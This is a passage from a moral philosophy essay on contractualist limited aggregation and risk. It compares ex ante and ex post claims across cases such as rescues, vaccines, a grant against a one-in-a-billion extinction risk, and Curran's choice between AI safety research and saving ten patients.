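This means overriding what both boys want. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, whom Rüger quotes, describe a planner who would "stand alone against the unanimous wishes of her constituency". Frick has a related objection. If a girl called Clara were choosing only for herself between his first two vaccines, she could sensibly take the riskier one and would have no complaint if she died. But on the *ex post* reading, she would have a full complaint if a million other children took the same risk with her. Frick finds this odd, and suspects it involves adding up objections across different possible worlds.

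Michael Otsuka's *Risking Life and Limb* (2015) defends a form of aggregation here. Steuwer explains that if we know exactly one of forty million Californians will die, their small complaints add up to the predicament of a real person, whereas the annoyance of millions of football fans doesn't add up to anything that any of them will experience. So Otsuka can count the Californians' risks without also letting the fans outweigh Jones in the transmitter room.

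None of this yet supports the grant. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't apply, because learning whether the grant would avert a catastrophe would change what the funder should do. An *ex post* reading needs some way to weigh the possibilities against each other.

### Claims that belong to "someone"

Steuwer distinguishes three versions of *ex post* limited aggregation. One, the actualist version, gives a funder no guidance beforehand, though some philosophers do think that right and wrong depend on actual results. Steuwer names Judith Jarvis Thomson as a defender of that general idea and Sune Holm as the clearest supporter of the actualist version. On this version, a funder who makes the grant will almost certainly turn out to have acted wrongly, because five people will have died for nothing.

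Another version gives the claim to "someone", meaning whoever has the strongest claim in each possible outcome. In Reibetanz's field, this is the labourer who hits the mine. Different labourers hit it in different outcomes, but somebody is seriously injured in every outcome, so we can give "the worst-off labourer" a full claim without knowing who that is.

Reibetanz measures a claim by the death that may follow only when somebody is certain to be harmed. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on certainty. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Somebody is then certain to be harmed, unless the coin could land on its edge and harm nobody. It would be strange if this remote possibility required a completely different way of measuring claims.

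Otsuka instead discounts the claim by the probability that nobody will be harmed. In one of his cases, *Guns*, forty million Californians each have a gun pointed at them. Each gun operates randomly and independently, with a one-in-forty-million chance of killing the person it points at. Steuwer calculates a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two do and an 8% chance that at least three do. On the invented scale, the worst-off Californian has a claim of 63 against the guns, although each named Californian has a claim of only 0.0000025.

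The second worst-off Californian may die too. Steuwer therefore suggests that a defender of this version should rank everyone by how badly they fare in each outcome and give each place in the ranking its own discounted claim. "The second worst-off Californian" then has a claim of 26 and the third worst-off a claim of 8.

### Eight billion separate risks

We can apply this method to a variant of the grant case. Suppose each of the 8 billion people faces an independent one-in-a-billion risk of death, which the grant would remove. The money could still save five identified people from certain death instead. Without the grant, each person has a 0.999999999 chance of surviving. The probability that they all survive is this number raised to the power of 8 billion, or about 0.0003. So there is about a 99.97% chance that at least one person will die if the funder doesn't make the grant, and the expected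 number of deaths is eight, as before.

The *ex ante* reading gives everyone a claim of 0.0000001, as in the original case. With places in a ranking, the claims look like this:

| Place in the ranking | Chance that the person in this place dies without the grant | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 99.97% | 99.97 |
| Second worst-off | 99.7% | 99.7 |
| Fifth worst-off | 90% | 90 |
| Eighth worst-off | 55% | 55 |
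| Twelfth worst-off | 11% | 11 |
| Thirteenth worst-off | 6% | 6 |

With a threshold of 10, only the first twelve claims count. They add up to about 787, against 500 for the five identified people, so the funder should make the grant. On the *ex ante* reading, the rescue wins by 500 to 0. The two calculations use the same risks and differ only in how they pick out the people who hold the claims.

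This result depends on the other places in the ranking. If only the worst-off person had a claim, the claims for the grant would come to 99.97 and those for the rescue to 500. Rüger defends a rule that never adds claims together. Under this rule, we should choose the option with the weakest expected strongest complaint, which we find by multiplying the strongest complaint in each outcome by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. The expected strongest complaint is 100 against the grant and 99.97 against the rescue, so the funder should rescue the five. If ten times as many people were at risk, the expected deaths would rise to eighty, but the grant could still do no better than tie.

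Steuwer doubts that a place in a ranking can have a claim, since it doesn't pick out a particular person before we act. A US president whose policy will kill Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara can try to justify it to her. But if a random process has yet to select the victim, an apology to "the Californian who is going to die" isn't addressed to anyone in particular. Otsuka would reply that the victim will still be a real person, with a life as valuable as Charlotte Williams's. In the variant of the grant case, several such people will almost certainly die, and it seems hard to tell their families that nobody had a strong claim because nobody could have identified the victims in advance.

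Victor Tadros thinks that the certainty of a death matters in itself. Suppose one option will kill exactly one person, while the other has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. Both have one expected death, but Tadros would choose the second because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid a definite death. He argues that two deaths are separate losses to two people, so they are not twice as hard to justify as one.

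Steuwer answers that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not someone else dies too. Giving extra weight to the first death means giving less to the second victim for a reason that has nothing to do with that victim. This seems right, but it is a problem for the version that looks only at "someone". If all 8 billion risks came true together or not at all, the expected number of deaths would still be eight, but the chance that anyone would die would fall from 99.97% to one in a billion, and the worst-off person's claim would shrink with it. Steuwer thinks such cases call for a version that counts everyone who would be harmed in the worst outcome.

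### Claims that depend on the state of the world

The third version counts people's claims separately in each state of the world, as with Anne, Beth and Carla in the mine. Steuwer calls these *ex post* claims, and each holds only if that state is the actual one. We know what to do when every state favours the same act, but when different states favour different acts, we need to combine claims from several states. Steuwer tests three rules for doing so, each of which fails in a different rescue case.

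The most natural rule applies Voorhoeve's relevance test inside each state. We drop the claims irrelevant to the strongest competing claim in the same state, multiply the remaining claims by the probability of that state, and add them up. (Lazar has proposed a more elaborate principle of this kind.) This rule fails in *Uncertain Rescue*. Anne is trapped, and rescuers heard signs of life a few seconds ago, but there is a very small chance that she will be dead when they reach her. The money for her rescue could instead cure a great many sore throats.

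Suppose the chance that Anne is dead is 1%, and a sore throat has a strength of 0.001. In the state where Anne is alive, the sore throats are irrelevant and we ignore them. In the state where she is dead, she has no claim, so the sore throats count. After discounting for probability, Anne's claim is 99 and each sore throat has a claim of 0.00001. Ten million sore throats add up to 100, so we should leave Anne in the mine.

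Almost no rescue is certain to succeed, so Steuwer concludes that limited aggregation would make practically no difference in real life if it worked this way. That is slightly too strong, because the number of sore throats needed to outweigh Anne's life grows as the rescue becomes more reliable. If everyone on Earth had a sore throat, Anne would still come first as long as the chance of failure was below about one in 80,000. But few rescues are that reliable, and limited aggregationists wanted to say that no number of sore throats could outweigh her life.

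We could stop the sore throats from counting by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim in any state. On this rule, the sore throats are irrelevant in *Uncertain Rescue* because Anne may be alive. One reason for the rule comes from Kamm, who thinks it would be disrespectful to consider somebody's sore throat when deciding whose life to save. It might seem just as disrespectful when there is only some chance that a life is at stake.

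*Desperate Rescue* illustrates the problem with this view. Rescuers have heard nothing from Anne for a long time, and it would be a miracle if she were alive. The money for the search could instead relieve a large group of people of moderate chronic pain, which is not bad enough to be relevant to a certain death. Since Anne might be alive, the view implies that her undiscounted claim excludes the claims of everyone in pain, so we must send the rescuers even if her chance of being alive is one in a million, and however many people we leave in pain. Steuwer finds this absurd. The same problem would arise well beyond mine rescues, since nearly everything we do has some remote chance of preventing or causing a death.

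The obvious repair is to discount claims by their probability before testing them for relevance. If Anne has a one-in-a-million chance of being alive, her claim falls from 100 to 0.0001 and no longer excludes anyone's chronic pain. If she has a 99% chance, her claim is 99 and still excludes the sore throats. This rule gives the right answers in both cases, but Steuwer rejects it because of a third case, *Anonymous Rescue*.

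Ten thousand people were aboard a sinking ship. We know that at most one is still alive, but not who, and there is about a 50% chance that nobody is. We can either send a rescue mission or give a small benefit to a very large group of people. Each passenger is the survivor in one state of the world, which has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so discounting reduces a passenger's claim from 100 to 0.005. Suppose the claim to the small benefit has a strength of 1, which is far too little to count against a certain death. In the state where nobody on the ship is alive, this claim is 0.5 after discounting. The passengers' claims are only a hundredth as strong, so they do not count against it.

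If the captain were the only person who might still be alive, with the same 50% chance, the captain's claim would be 50. The claims to the small benefit would then not count, and we would have to attempt the rescue. The rule thus gives an identified victim priority over an anonymous one, which is the bias that *ex post* views were supposed to avoid.

The result is even stranger in the variant with 8 billion separate risks. Each possible combination of victims is a different state, so almost every state is extremely improbable. The most probable state, at about 0.03%, is the one in which nobody at risk dies. In that state, the five identified people have claims of about 0.03 each, which are so much stronger than any other group's discounted claims that everyone else's are disregarded. The funder should therefore rescue the five because of a state that almost certainly doesn't obtain.

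A defender could reply that we have divided the possibilities too finely. If it doesn't matter who is alive on the ship, we can merge the 10,000 states into one in which somebody is alive. That state has a probability of 50%, so the claim is 50 and the rescue goes ahead. Steuwer has two objections to this reply.

One is that it assumes what defenders of *ex post* views set out to prove. If we treat Adam's being the lucky boy and Bill's being the lucky boy as the same state, the risky treatment involves no uncertainty and just produces a winner and a loser. Someone who favours it because both boys would want it could no longer state that reason. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve instead distinguish the two states and then argue that the difference doesn't matter.

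The other objection is that the states may differ in more than the victim's name. Suppose that each of the 10,000 passengers faces a different harm, ranging from the loss of a limb to death. We can no longer merge the states as morally alike, so we discount each claim separately and none of them counts. We would then have to rescue someone who, if alive, was sure to lose exactly a limb, but not someone who would lose at least that much.

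We might merge the states anyway and say that somebody will suffer *at least* the loss of a limb. Steuwer tests this with an example that measures claims on a scale from 0 to 1. There is a 50% chance that the rescue helps nobody, and there are ten other states, each with a probability of 5%, in which the claims to rescue rise from 0.55 to 1 in equal steps. The claims on the other side have a strength of 0.1 and are ignored if a competing claim is at least six times as strong. If we merge the ten states, someone has a claim of at least 0.55, which is halved to 0.275 because the rescue has a 50% chance of helping. The other side's claims in the state where the rescue is useless are also halved, to 0.05. The ratio is 5.5, so the smaller claims count. If there were instead a single victim with a claim of 0.6, the ratio would be exactly six and the smaller claims would be ignored. The rescue therefore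 loses its priority because the claim is slightly below 0.6 in one state, even though it is above 0.6 in most of the others.

Steuwer also considers comparing only the strongest discounted claim in each state, without adding any together. A single possible outcome would then determine the choice. Even if it makes sense to be guided by the person with the most at stake, that is no reason to ignore every possibility except the worst.

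A more modest *ex post* view would apply only when the claims in every state favour the same act, or at least none favours another. It would imply that we should save whichever miner is trapped, but it wouldn't settle any of Steuwer's three rescues, or the grant. Going back to the claims of "someone" would help with the ship, since there is a 50% chance that someone is alive, but would bring back the difficulty about people who live or die together. Steuwer takes all this as support for the *ex ante* reading. This support is limited, since the failure of these rules doesn't make it any more plausible to let ten people die for the sake of one hand.

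### Vaccines, aircraft and ordinary driving

An *ex post* view may also forbid too much. Endörfer (2025) points out in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that whenever we drive to work, there is a small risk that the brakes will fail and cause an accident. Over enough journeys, some people are sure to die. If we give these victims full claims against a practice that mostly saves other people time, it seems we must ban it. Suikkanen lists several philosophers who make the same objection about aviation and building bridges. Frick's version concerns Vaccine 2, which would leave about a thousand children to die.

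The vaccine is a problem mainly for people who refuse to add up claims. If a death has a strength of 100 and a paralysed leg has a strength of 20, the leg is relevant to the death, and the claims of 999,000 people with a paralysed leg add up to almost 20 million, compared with 100,000 for a thousand deaths. An *ex post* limited aggregationist can therefore choose the riskier vaccine, as Frick does. Driving is harder to defend in this way, because saving ten minutes on a journey is not relevant to a death, however many journeys there are.

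Scanlon answered that we may continue such activities as long as we take reasonable precautions. Elizabeth Ashford and James Lenman have criticised this answer. Suikkanen reports another from Holm and Aaron James, who argue that activities like aviation also save lives and prevent other serious burdens. Anyone a ban would leave to die has a claim against it as strong as a crash victim's claim against flying. This defends aviation as a whole well, but it does little to justify weekend flights to the beach, because we could ban those and still let aircraft carry patients and medicines.

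Suikkanen tries to meet the objection by adding another kind of complaint. Suppose Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head and the gun doesn't fire. Smith can still complain that Jones exposed him to a serious risk. If the gun does fire, Smith can complain about both the risk and being shot. Suikkanen would add these two complaints together, which contractualists allow because both belong to the same person. Suikkanen would then compare people's combined complaints once the outcome is known.

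In Frick's vaccine example, a boy called Ben would have a paralysed leg under the safer vaccine, after living with a 100% risk of it. A boy called Stephen would die under the other vaccine, after living with a 0.1% risk of death. Although Stephen would suffer the greater harm, Ben would have run the greater risk. If risks ground strong enough complaints, Ben's complaint about harm and risk together is stronger than Stephen's, and we may use the vaccine that kills Stephen.

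This works only if the complaint about risk is very strong. On the invented scale, Stephen's death is 80 points worse than Ben's paralysed leg. The expected harm is 20 from Ben's risk and 0.1 from Stephen's. If a complaint about a risk were only as strong as the expected harm, adding it to the complaint about what actually happened would give Ben a total of 40 and Stephen 100.1. Ben's total is higher only if complaints about risk count for more than four times the expected harm. It is hard to see why being certain to lose the use of a leg should be four times as bad as losing it.

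Suikkanen doesn't fix the weight of these complaints, and argues that for any plausible set of verdicts about such cases, some version of the view will match it. This protects the view from counterexamples, but we then have to know the right verdicts before we can choose a version. Rüger objects that Frick's appeal to well-being leaves his theory with too many free parameters, and the same objection seems to apply here.

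Suikkanen also gives identified victims an extra complaint. People in a community assure each other, often tacitly, that they will help in an emergency. If we leave a trapped miner to die in order to make the mine safer, he loses his life and finds that he could not rely on this assurance. The miners who would die in later accidents have no such complaint. Suikkanen thinks this justifies rescuing one miner even when the safety work would prevent two expected deaths. But with a million miners at risk and 20,000 expected deaths, the future victims could add that a policy of always rescuing the trapped miner had exposed them to serious danger throughout their lives, and the safety work should come first.

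The five people in the grant case could also complain of being abandoned. In the variant with separate risks, this complaint would add to their 500 points, and would reverse the result if it were worth more than about 57 points to each of them. So even an *ex post* reading that counts every expected victim may not favour the grant.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* treats the *ex ante* and *ex post* views as the two prominent contractualist accounts of risk, and argues that the *ex ante* view fails to give the right conclusion about compensating victims after a risk has come true. For example, a car might cripple a pedestrian. On the *ex ante* view, allowing people to drive was a good bet for the pedestrian, as for everyone else, and losing a good bet is not usually a ground for complaint. On the *ex post* view, the injury itself grounds a complaint, and compensation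 is a natural way to answer it.

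## Risks that kill everyone or no one

An *ex post* view can favour the grant when each of the 8 billion people runs a separate risk, because the grant then has only about a 0.03% chance of saving nobody and about an 81% chance of saving more people than the five whom the funder could rescue instead. If the risk is one of extinction, the grant still averts eight expected deaths, but it has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody.

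### Arthur's choice

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that this difference matters a great deal. Curran criticizes longtermism, the view that we should give priority to improving the very far future because so many people may live then. But the paper's central case concerns people alive now. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay either for research on AI security or for a medical procedure for ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly live with it. A country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation to the research would halve that risk. The research would avert fifty expected deaths and the procedure ten.

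On the *ex ante* reading, each of the hundred million people has a claim of only 0.00005 on the invented scale, and Curran argues that claims this weak are irrelevant to the patients' claims. Readers of Frick will expect this conclusion. Curran also argues, more surprisingly, that it should hold on an *ex post* view.

The catastrophe will kill either all hundred million members of the public or none of them, and there is only a 0.00005% chance that Arthur's donation makes the difference. Curran therefore lists a hundred million claims against death and discounts each by 99.99995%, while the patients' claims keep almost their full strength. One might object that a hundred members of the public will die if Arthur treats the patients, whereas fifty members of the public and the ten patients will die if he funds the research, which makes forty fewer deaths. Curran replies that there is no possible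 outcome in which a hundred or fifty members of the public die.

Adding up all the claims would still favour the research. Curran (2022) calculates in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, an earlier version of the paper, that the hundred million discounted claims are together worth about fifty full ones. If we never add claims together, each patient's claim wins easily. A limited aggregationist could favour the research only if the hundred million claims were relevant to the patients' claims. Curran thinks they are not, partly because nobody could justifiably refuse to save a stranger's life to avoid so small a risk to their own.

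Curran also considers what Arthur could say to the patients. If the hundred million risks were separate, he could tell them that he expected about fifty other people to die if he saved them. He could say this confidently, because the chance that the research would save ten people or fewer is below one in a hundred billion. When the risk is all-or-nothing, he cannot tell them this, since he is almost certain that nobody else will die because he chose to treat them. Curran doubts that Arthur could then count the hundred million weak claims against the patients without disrespecting them.

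This argument has trouble with larger risks. Suppose the research would lower the probability of the catastrophe by forty percentage points. Arthur would still think it more likely than not that saving the ten would lead to no other deaths, so he could not say that he expected any. Yet it would not be disrespectful to tell the patients that a hundred million other people had a 40% chance of dying for lack of the research. Curran can answer that a claim of 40 is strong enough to count. But then the size of the discount decides the matter, and what Arthur expects adds little.

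Curran's other reason is the separateness of persons. If Arthur expects nobody to die for lack of the research, then the combined claim of the hundred million seems to belong to a fictional being, like the sum of many headaches. This reason seems weaker. When fifty people die in fifty separate accidents, each suffers only one death, and so would each of the hundred million. The two cases differ in how likely it is that anyone will die, but no one person bears the combined loss in either.

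### Equal expected deaths

Behind these arguments is Curran's more general view that expected deaths have no moral importance in themselves. They are a useful guide when they match what we can reasonably expect to happen, as they do with separate risks, and a poor one when they don't. Curran therefore rejects what Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, the principle that we should treat two cases alike if they differ only in how the same expected loss is spread over the possible outcomes.

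Zameska also rejects the principle, but on the ground that we owe justification only to people who exist. This view runs into difficulty when the closed box is larger. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the box contains a hundred people, all of whom will die if we destroy it, and the alternative is still to fire the revolver at a person standing in front of us. Zameska's view seems to require us to destroy the box. Zameska concedes that this looks extremely implausible, but attributes it to contractualism's general ban on adding up claims.

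Zameska also suggests that an *ex post* view might discount a claim only by the chance that its holder doesn't exist. The 8 billion all exist, so their claims would keep a strength of 100, and a limited aggregationist would make the grant. But every other remote risk of death to a living person would also count as much as a certain death.

The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a different doubt in the comments on an online *Summary* of Curran's earlier version. Either a hundred million people die or nobody does, and he asked why a death that never happens should give anyone an *ex post* complaint. He found the position "a bit unstable". The reply was that we need guidance before we know the outcome, which is also Steuwer's point against the actualist version. The reply also said that without discounting, we would not be permitted to relieve someone's horrid migraine if doing so had a one-in-100-billion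 chance of killing a bystander.

For all-or-nothing risks, Chappell has a point. Once we discount the *ex post* claims, they are the same as the *ex ante* ones. In the New York lottery, the two readings differ because the worst-off New Yorker is certain to die, while any named one will probably live. When everyone lives or dies together, the worst-off person is no more likely to die than anyone else. The *ex post* reading was attractive because it let us recognise a victim whom nobody could name in advance. With an all-or-nothing risk, we already know who would die if anyone did.

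### Whether to discount before or after the relevance test

The grant case works like Arthur's. If we give a single claim to "someone", its strength is 0.0000001, because there is one chance in a billion that anyone dies for lack of the grant. If we instead give a claim to each place in a ranking of the victims from worst-off down, there are 8 billion claims, but each still has a strength of 0.0000001, because the person in each place has the same one-in-a-billion chance of dying. No claim comes near the threshold of 10, so the rescue wins by 500 to 0.

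We get a different answer if we take the states of the world one at a time and test for relevance before discounting. In one of the two states that matter, which has a probability of one in a billion, the grant would avert the catastrophe, and 8 billion people have claims of 100. In the other, the grant would make no difference, and they have no claims. The five have claims of 100 in both states. (In the first, they would die in the catastrophe anyway, but that state is so improbable that this hardly affects the total.) Every claim is against death, so all of them pass the test. When we then multiply by the probabilities, the 8 billion claims total 800 and the other five total 500, so the funder should make the grant.

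If we discount first, all 8 billion claims fail the relevance test and the rescue wins. The two calculations differ only in the order of their steps. The order would not matter to a full aggregationist, because multiplying each claim by one in a billion and adding the results gives the same total as adding the claims and then multiplying. It matters to a limited aggregationist because a claim that fails the relevance test gets no weight. So if we discount first, the grant loses however many people it protects, even though it would win if we tested first and it protected more than 5 billion.

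The verdicts for the grant case and for its variant with 8 billion separate risks are as follows:

| Procedure | Separate risks | All-or-nothing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give "someone" one claim, discount it, then test | Rescue, 500 to 99.97 | Rescue, 500 to 0 |
| Give each place in the ranking a claim, discount, then test | Grant, 787 to 500 | Rescue, 500 to 0 |
| Test the claims inside each state, then discount | Grant, 800 to 500 | Grant, 800 to 500 |
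| Discount the claims in each state, then test across states | Rescue | Rescue, 500 to 0 |

Only the ranking treats the two kinds of risk differently, as Curran thinks we should.

Kacper Kowalczyk raised the objection about the order of steps with Curran, who answers it with an example. A new flight path over a remote island would shorten many journeys but carry a tiny risk of a plane falling on the island's only inhabitant. Surely we may open the route. But if we test for relevance before discounting, the travellers' claims are irrelevant to the islander's claim against death, so we ignore them and may not open the route. We could then never accept any risk of death for the sake of smaller benefits, which Curran thinks would make *ex post* views unworkably cautious.

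The example refutes a rule that compares claims across all states of the world before discounting them. That rule also requires a search for Anne when only a miracle could have kept her alive. But the example does not refute the rule that favours the grant, which compares claims separately within each state. In the state where a plane would fall on the island, the travellers' claims are irrelevant. In the far more likely state where no plane would fall, the islander has no claim, so the travellers' claims count. Suppose the risk is one in ten million and each traveller has a claim of 0.001. The islander's discounted claim is 0.00001, so even one traveller's claim is enough to justify opening the route.

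The rule that applies its test inside each state has the opposite fault, as Steuwer showed with *Uncertain Rescue*. It counts trivial claims too easily, so that enough sore throats outweigh an almost certain rescue. This fault does no harm in the grant case, where everybody's claim is a claim against death, but that gives a funder only a weak reason to rely on the rule. If a rule lets sore throats outweigh Anne's life, we can hardly trust it to determine when small claims matter, even if its answer about the grant happens to be right. Francis reaches a similar answer about small risks of death by a different argument.

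### How much the number of victims matters

Steuwer worries about correlated risks, which tend to come true together. If only "someone" has a claim against such a risk, that claim may be too weak to be relevant to a sore throat, in which case we should cure sore throats instead of averting the risk, no matter how many people it would kill. The grant is an extreme example. If a sore throat counts as 0.001, someone's claim to the grant is only one ten-thousandth as strong as a claim to have a sore throat cured. A funder who could either make the grant or cure a single sore throat would have to cure the sore throat.

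Steuwer's remedy is to count everyone who would die in the worst outcome. Curran already counts all of them, including the hundred million on Arthur's list, but discounts each claim before testing whether it is relevant, so the number of claims never affects the result. On the invented scale, 8 billion claims of 0.0000001 are irrelevant to one sore throat. The remedy therefore works only if the additional claims can pass the relevance test.

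A defender might say that limited aggregation always ignores the number of irrelevant claims, and that we accepted this for any number of headaches. But the number of victims affects the result in a stranger way when the ranking treats separate and all-or-nothing risks differently. Suppose the 8 billion people live in buildings, and each building independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fire that kills everyone inside. Whatever the size of the buildings, each person's risk is one in a billion and the expected number of deaths is eight.

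With ten people in each building, there is about a 55% chance of at least one fire and a 19% chance of at least two. The ten worst-off people each have a claim of 55 and the next ten each have a claim of 19. These claims total about 742, more than the five's 500, so the funder should prevent the fires. With seventy-five people in each building, the chance of a fire is just over 10%. The seventy-five worst-off people have claims that barely pass the threshold and total about 759, so the funder should still prevent the fires. With seventy-six people in each building, the chance is just under 10%, so none of the building occupants' claims passes the threshold and the funder should rescue the five.

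Any threshold has to exclude some claims that are only slightly weaker than others it admits, and a different threshold would move this jump to buildings of another size. The jump seems wrong because adding one more person to each building changes neither anyone's risk nor how bad each death would be. It only means that each victim dies alongside one more person. Steuwer's objection to Tadros, that this makes no death less bad for the person who dies, applies here too.

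One could still think that Arthur should treat the ten patients. It seems to matter that they will certainly die and that the research will almost certainly save nobody. The example of the buildings makes it hard to accept that the ranking explains why these facts matter, but it doesn't show that we are wrong to think they do.

Curran admits that the argument excludes more than spending on the far future. Very plausibly, it also excludes many things we do now, such as preparing for natural disasters, which usually protects a whole population against something that probably won't happen. Curran leaves open whether this is evidence against limited aggregation and its stricter relatives. We should not let an unconscious man die on a railway track to keep a train's passengers from being late, however many passengers there are, and we should at least be permitted to work on catastrophic risks.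 Curran suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently support both judgments.

### High starting risks and people alive now

The risk in Arthur's country starts at only one in a million, so the case may look unfair to the many people who worry about catastrophes and think the risks are far higher. Curran replies that the starting level hardly matters. The claims are weak because the donation changes the risk so little. Cutting a risk from 20% to 19.99995% gives each person the same benefit as cutting it from one in a million to five in ten million.

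This is right about the arithmetic, and it applies to the grant, which by stipulation cuts the risk by one in a billion whatever the starting risk. A high starting risk would slightly weaken the claims of the five, who would have to face it after their rescue. If AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after the rescue, the five's claims might fall from 100 to 80 and the threshold from 10 to 8, which would not help the 8 billion.

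Curran allows that a high starting risk could matter in one way, because it makes people's prospects worse and many philosophers give extra weight to the claims of the worse off. But in the grant case, each of the 8 billion claims would need a hundred million times its normal strength to reach the threshold. The five are also even worse off, since they are certain to die without help.

Curran argues that we should expect the change in risk to be small because we cannot predictably control the very far future. An act's effects generally become harder to foresee the further ahead we look, though there are exceptions, such as leaving money in trust. This explanation is plausible for people who will live thousands of years from now, but it doesn't explain why Arthur can do so little for people who face a catastrophe within their own lifetimes. Curran uses Arthur's choice as a stand-in for decisions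 about the far future and stipulates the size of the effect.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, makes a parallel argument from the *ex ante* reading. A donor can give a million dollars either to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does research on AI. The cash would certainly help about a thousand households, while the research has a very small probability of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Heikkinen thinks that, on the most plausible views that restrict aggregation, the donor should choose GiveDirectly, and adds that any attempt to reduce existential risk has only a tiny probability of success.

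Heikkinen also argues that claims against extinction are weak because coming into existence is plausibly a smaller benefit to a future person than escaping extreme poverty. This reason doesn't apply to people alive now, who would lose lives they already have. The grant case leaves out future generations, so neither this reason nor Curran's point about the far future applies, and the claims are weak only because the probability is small.

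We may also expect a small probability because a single donation is usually a minor part of a large effort, and because nobody may know which research would make AI safer. But these reasons depend on the particular donation, so we can't conclude in advance that everything we might do about a risk to living people will have a tiny effect. Reducing the risk to everyone alive by one in ten thousand, Rethink Priorities' figure, would avert 800,000 expected deaths. Even so, each person's discounted claim would be only 0.01, a thousandth of what the threshold requires, so a funder who discounts claims before testing their relevance would still rescue the five.

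## Deciding when a small chance of death is large enough to count

The threshold of one tenth used so far is only illustrative. Anyone who defends limited aggregation needs a reason to set the threshold at one level rather than another, and that reason has to apply to small chances of death as well as to headaches. This matters most to people who discount claims before testing them. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, traces the difference between the two readings to where we put the word "expected". We can minimise either the total of relevant expected harm or the expected total of relevant harm. Only the first requires us to compare a small chance of death with a certain death.

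### What one person may refuse a stranger

Voorhoeve tests a claim by asking whether the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of saving a stranger's life. The test is based on the idea that people may care more about themselves than about strangers, within limits. In his example, a man is about to become paraplegic and a stranger has a terminal illness. Nobody is to blame for either condition, nobody else can help, and the man can pay to treat only one of them. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but the man may treat himself.

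Voorhoeve can explain why choosing between saving one person from paraplegia and another from death feels so different from choosing between curing a headache and preventing a death. If we imagine being each person in turn, the first choice leaves us torn because each person could permissibly put his own claim first. The second does not, because even the person with the headache ought to want the other to be saved.

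Suppose you could spare another person a harm by suffering a different harm yourself. Your complaint against your harm is relevant to theirs only if you would be permitted to refuse this sacrifice. Voorhoeve applies this test to harms that are certain. Curran extends it to chances of harm and calls it the Sacrifice Test. The test is only a necessary condition, so a claim that passes may still not count.

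In Curran's example, Harry is out for a stroll when he sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably die if Harry does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and has poor visibility. Harry can't see any traffic, but there is a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him if he crosses. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If he must, a complaint against a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a complaint against likely death, and still less to a complaint against certain death.

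A one-in-a-billion risk fails this test by a wide margin. Francis cites roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States, so a single trip is about a hundred times riskier. Yet it would plainly be wrong to refuse to drive a dying stranger to hospital for fear of a crash.

The test is less clear about larger risks. Someone could surely refuse to run a 5% risk of death for a stranger, although a claim of 5 is below the illustrative threshold of 10. Reasonable people could disagree about whether we owe it to a stranger to run a risk of one in ten thousand, which is about the risk of a thousand car trips. Rethink Priorities attributes a risk reduction of that size to work on extinction. So the Sacrifice Test might admit claims that a threshold of one tenth excludes, but it is hard to see how it could admit the claims in the grant case.

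Curran considers the objection that people might react differently to a more abstract case, where the only way to stop someone from choking is to enter a lottery with a small chance of death. Curran is not sure of having the same reaction, and would in any case give more weight to how we think about everyday risks. This seems right for very small risks. People run a risk greater than one in a billion whenever they drive to the shops, so anyone who refused to take such a risk to save a life would seem to be objecting to the lottery rather than the danger.

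### From one person's duty to 8 billion people

Harry's case concerns one person's own risk. Suppose instead that the child will live only if everyone on Earth crosses a road, and that each crossing carries a separate one-in-a-billion risk of death. Each person, considered alone, has the same reason to cross as Harry. Yet we could expect about eight of them to die to save one child, and few people would think we should send them. A limited aggregationist would say that everyone on Earth should put up with a headache to save the child. The Sacrifice Test treats the crossings and the headaches alike, though they seem very different.

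Curran could answer that when the risks are separate, an *ex post* view should look at the deaths we expect, which give rise to claims as strong as the child's. The test would then exclude only claims that are still weak when assessed this way. But the claims in the grant case are weak in this sense, so the test would still exclude them. A closer parallel would be a case in which saving the child carries a single one-in-a-billion risk of killing everyone at once. What we should do in that case is much less obvious, and Harry's duty to cross the road does not seem to settle it. A mother who would run the risk herself without hesitation might still object to running it with her children and everyone she knows.

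A contractualist would reply that each of those people can object only on their own behalf, and that none of them could refuse so small a risk either. This reply is consistent, but it depends on the assumption that we should compare people one at a time. Voorhoeve acknowledges this assumption in responding to Halstead, who had objected that we fail to sympathise with people who have headaches only because we compare each of them singly with the dying person, when that method of comparison is what is in dispute. Voorhoeve answers that the test was never meant to justify one-to-one comparison. He assumes that such comparison has some merit, and uses the test to identify the departures from it that would be especially serious.

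The test therefore shows that none of the 8 billion could permissibly put avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death ahead of saving somebody's life. It does not refute the view that they may together ask for what none could ask for alone. Lazar has proposed a version of the test that takes into account what a whole group would have to sacrifice.

### Whether counting the risk is an insult

Kamm explains irrelevance in terms of respect for the person with most to lose. Under her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, as Tomlin summarises it, some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when others have much more at stake. Kamm applies this even to ties. If we can save either of two dying people, and saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat, we should not choose whom to save on that basis. She also thinks it would be disrespectful to attend to people who face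 paraplegia when someone else will die, but not disrespectful to attend to people who face quadriplegia. A harm must therefore be more serious for Kamm than for Voorhoeve before it counts against a death.

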